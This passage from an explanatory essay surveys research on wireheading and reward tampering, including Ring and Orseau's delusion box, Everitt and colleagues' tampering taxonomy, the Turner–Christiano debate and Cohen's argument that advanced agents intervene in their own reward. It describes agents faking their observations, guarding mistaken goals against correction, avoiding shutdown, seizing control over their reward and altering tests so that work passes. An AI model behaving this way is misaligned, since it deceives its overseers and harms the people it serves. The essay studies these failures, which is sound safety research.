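The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *m* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. The maximum reward is 1, so using the box brings an expected average of at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone brings at most *pm* + (1 − *p*), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*), and possibly at lower values. This threshold is about 0.67 if *m* is 0.5 and about 0.91 if *m* is 0.9,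 so an agent that already does well may need to be surer that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, even though it looks like something a supporter of the outcome definition would build, because Ring and Orseau define its goal over observations only. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose a real delivery takes five steps and the box takes two to produce the matching pictures. The delivery is worth 1/32 and the pictures are worth *p*/4, so the agent prefers the box when *p* exceeds 1/8.

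Suppose an agent ranks the sight of a parcel on the shelf above everything else, and a box shows it a picture of that scene. By the agent's own ranking, the picture counts as a reward even under the outcome definition. That definition therefore excludes such tricks only if the goal ranks states of the world rather than what the agent sees.

Of the agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still observe everything else, while the other two have to replace their observations. Ring and Orseau then let the world change the agent's program as well, so that the agent has something to lose. In a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact, because its reward signal is already at its maximum and the only remaining danger is that something will interrupt it.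 Ring and Orseau support many of these results with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world in which one square lets the agent replace all its later reward signals with the largest number available, about 10¹⁶. This is far more than the agent can earn by the normal rules.

### A choice between points and parcels

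This behaviour is usually called *wireheading*, after the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the *inner reward*, which is the true usefulness of the current state, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives after a function *d* has acted on the inner reward. Without tampering, *d* changes nothing, but if the agent has altered its sensor to report 1 at all times, *d* turns every inner reward into 1.

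Suppose the parcel robot gets a new parcel every hour and has a 0.7 chance of delivering each one. The critic now judges deliveries by camera. The robot could spend the first hour mounting a photograph of a full shelf in front of that camera instead of working, and it would then receive a point every hour.

| Length of shift | Plan | Expected observed reward | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
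| 3 hours | Deliver parcels | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 hours | Put up the photograph | 2 | 0 |
| 10 hours | Deliver parcels | 7 | 7 |
| 10 hours | Put up the photograph | 9 | 0 |

A robot that maximises deliveries works through both shifts, while one that maximises the signal works through the short shift but puts up the photograph in the long one. At four hours, the photograph starts to earn more than honest work, with 3 points against 2.8. An engineer who tested both robots for three hours would see the same behaviour and might conclude that they had the same goal.

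### Writing the goal over the world

One remedy is to change what evaluates the agent's plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts with an agent whose human supervisor gives rewards by pressing a button. A clever agent would rather control the button than work out what the supervisor wants. Designers could instead build the reward-giver into the agent and use it to score the expected results of each plan. Any plan to hack this scorer would then be scored by the current, unhacked version. If that version gives points for parcels, the hacking plan gets a low score.

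Daniel Dewey called agents of this kind observation-utility maximisers in 2011. They can still learn what people want. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Dewey's agent as having a pool of possible utility functions and learning from experience how much weight to give each one. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its owner wants parcels on the shelf and a 0.2 chance that they should go to reception. Taking a parcel to the shelf has an expected utility of 0.8. Putting up the photograph has an expected utility of 0, because the owner doesn't want it in either case. Asking the owner first can raise the expected utility to 1, so the robot has a reason to ask.

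Unlike the goal-seeking agent, such an agent need not fall for the delusion box, because its utility function can take in the whole history, including its own actions. The function can score "put up a photograph, then saw a parcel" differently from "carried a parcel to the shelf, then saw a parcel", even though both end with the same picture. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable function of the history exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. But the function they use to show this rewards the agent for following that behaviour step by step, and someone who could write that function could usually program the behaviour directly.

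Hibbard's own solution is to have the agent learn a model of the world and compute utility from the model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. His belief that they are resting in the kitchen satisfies his wish for them to be well. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy it, because he knows he would learn nothing about his own dogs from the film.

One of his simulated worlds contains a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, and it can overwrite its observations. If it leaves them alone, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites them, it has to guess every time, and its average falls to 0.5. Self-deception therefore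 lowers this agent's utility, because its utility depends on keeping track of the variable.

The result depends on the world staying somewhat unpredictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by blinding itself. Designers using Hibbard's approach also have to describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" has to match something in that model, but it may not. Hibbard argues from two examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will behave this way.

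### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of corrupting a reward signal. An agent can change the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its code or influencing the people who update it. Or it can feed the function false information, as the robot does with its photograph.

Their example of the first is a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward function starts out wrong, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, but it is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two squares that flip these numbers. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best agent of each design would do:

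| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever signal will arrive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, expecting that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring that it may change | Leaves the squares alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
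| By the user's true preference, which it has to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the function the user would have given it if it had followed a harmless fixed policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't want to inflate its signal, but it protects its goal even if that goal is mistaken. The third agent avoids this problem because it is indifferent to future changes to its reward function, but it therefore also has no reason to guard that function against accidents. The fourth agent depends on its designers' assumptions about how the user's behaviour reveals what the user wants. It might also seek that information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

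These protections for the reward function don't prevent the agent from tampering with its inputs. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens. Everitt and colleagues' main solution, following Hibbard, is to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. They show that designers can combine this with the protections for the reward function, so that neither kind of tampering serves the agent's aims.

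The guarantee holds only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The reward function must also influence the world only through the agent's actions. This last condition fails if, say, people can read the reward function and treat the agent differently because of what it contains. Someone still has to specify a good reward function.

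A wrong model can also do plenty of harm without any tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Similarly, the parcel robot's model might confuse the right shelf with one in a nearby storeroom, where the robot has a 0.9 chance of leaving each parcel. Over ten hours, the robot expects to make 9 deliveries if it uses the storeroom and 7 if it uses the right room, so it chooses the storeroom and makes none. It maximises the outcome as well as its model allows, but the customers are no better off than with the photograph.

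### Whether training makes an agent want its reward

All these agents pursue what their designers wrote into them. A trained neural network is different because its designers choose the training signal, and training produces the network's aims. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that these aims will probably not be about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward.

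Reward strengthens whatever led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends, the way to the shop and the food, so those thoughts become more likely next time. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would become more likely instead. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it to be the main result.

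Turner imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that if it pressed the button, it would be trained to press buttons. If it cares about tidy rooms by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a button-pressing robot would tidy less.

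Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a point only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproductive success, but people still care about many other things.

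Some mathematical results guarantee a policy with the highest possible reward, but they require the agent to try everything often enough, which real agents don't do. Turner notes that under that requirement, a learning process could force a person to cross the world for a rewarding drug they had never taken.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly according to reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. The essay grants that the choice of algorithm might matter, and that an agent explicitly built to plan for reward will seize it. It also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model that has already learned from text.

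Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects in the comments under Turner's essay. He expects an agent that understands the world well to do better in training if it chooses whatever will bring reward than if it just tries to do the task, so training would gradually favour reward-seeking. He thinks limited exploration can prevent this only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which is rare.

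Steven Byrnes disagreed, because an agent might come to care about the task early, while doing it still earns reward, and then avoid experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the reward is wrong only in extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes the button. But when people score an agent's work, their scores nearly always differ slightly from what they want, so an agent can nearly always gain a little by considering what the scorer will like. This looks like the hardest objection for Turner to answer, because these small errors favor pleasing the scorer throughout training. Byrnes replied that other features of the training method could still outweigh a small advantage in reward.

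Turner's evidence from human life is mixed. Most people avoid addictive drugs, but Turner also thinks most would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Christiano adds that human brains do much more than search for rewarding policies, so they are a weak guide to what training does in machines.

### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

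Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent, which keeps observing rewards while it works and plans how to get more. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

Their main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain every reward so far. On the *distal* one, reward equals the number on the box, and on the *proximal* one, it equals the number that the camera sees. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions:

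1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks it must do this to succeed at unfamiliar tasks.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but expects ordinary progress to produce agents that meet it.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. A chess program might have such a bias, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that records wins.
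4. Testing the hypotheses costs little. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent can act on the world in enough ways that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run a test, such as holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The agent will then aim to control what the camera sees.

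The parcel robot example shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the robot expects 0.7 points an hour from honest work under either hypothesis. The photograph, which now takes no time to put up, brings 1 point an hour if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. If the hypotheses are equally likely, testing the photograph for an hour loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points on average, and each later hour gains an average of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The robot recovers that loss within two further hours. If it gives the proximal hypothesis only one chance in a thousand, it needs about 2,330 further hours. A bias towards the intended reading therefore has to be extremely strong to restrain an agent that plans far ahead.

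The last two assumptions make this dangerous. If staff noticed the missing parcels after four hours and switched the robot off, the original photograph plan would earn 3 points, while ten hours of honest work would earn 7. A signal maximiser would therefore behave well unless it could stop the staff from switching it off. Cohen similarly expects an agent that can't gain lasting control to avoid doing anything that looks bad. An agent that can gain control has no natural stopping point, because it can always make its reward slightly safer. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes it as competing with people for all usable energy to build a fortress around its camera. Tampering also wouldn't make the agent incompetent in the way that drugs can make an addict incompetent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious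 danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it.

Telling the agent when a reward doesn't count, perhaps with a button that cancels it, may not solve the problem. Cohen argues that the agent can adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Enough such complications might lead the agent to favour the distal hypothesis, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

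The fifth assumption seems the least secure. Whether an agent could gain lasting control depends on its powers and on what people do to prevent it, and the argument doesn't measure either.

In reply to Turner, Cohen also argues that an agent facing a series of new video games must find out what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can then interfere with that observation. Cohen doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. But he agrees that a narrowly trained program, such as one that plays chess, may never consider the proximal hypothesis. Turner would say that such a program just wants to win at chess, and Cohen thinks the two descriptions are equivalent.

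Much of the disagreement is therefore about which agents people will build. Turner's argument is stronger for a policy that gets rewards only in training and has learned one kind of task, while Cohen's is stronger for an agent that has to learn its goal from feedback as it works.

### Language models that pass the check and fail the task

Language-model agents have features of both. Training methods such as GRPO fit Turner's argument because they adjust the policy directly. But a coding agent also reads test reports while it works, and it may take them as evidence of what its user wants. If so, it could consider changing the tests as good as fixing the program.

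In *FeatureArc*, about three quarters of the programs that passed an agent's own tests after an earlier failure still failed the hidden tests. This rate reflects faults in the agents' tests rather than attempts to cheat, and stages that follow a failure are probably harder than average.

Kwon and colleagues' false scores are better evidence on whether models pursue a score. A model pursuing high scores should have copied its worst attempt much more often when the researchers marked that attempt as the best, but the false score made little difference. But because these scores appeared in the context, the result doesn't show whether the model had learned to aim at satisfying the checkers used in its training.

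Turner's definition suggests a more direct test. The hotel's coding agent could learn that its checker is broken and will fail any page with the right dates. It should correct the dates and accept the failing score if it wants the page to work, but leave them wrong if it wants the score. The experimenters would have to tell the agent clearly that the owner wants correct dates, because an agent that took the checker as the owner's instructions would also leave them wrong, even if it didn't care about the score.
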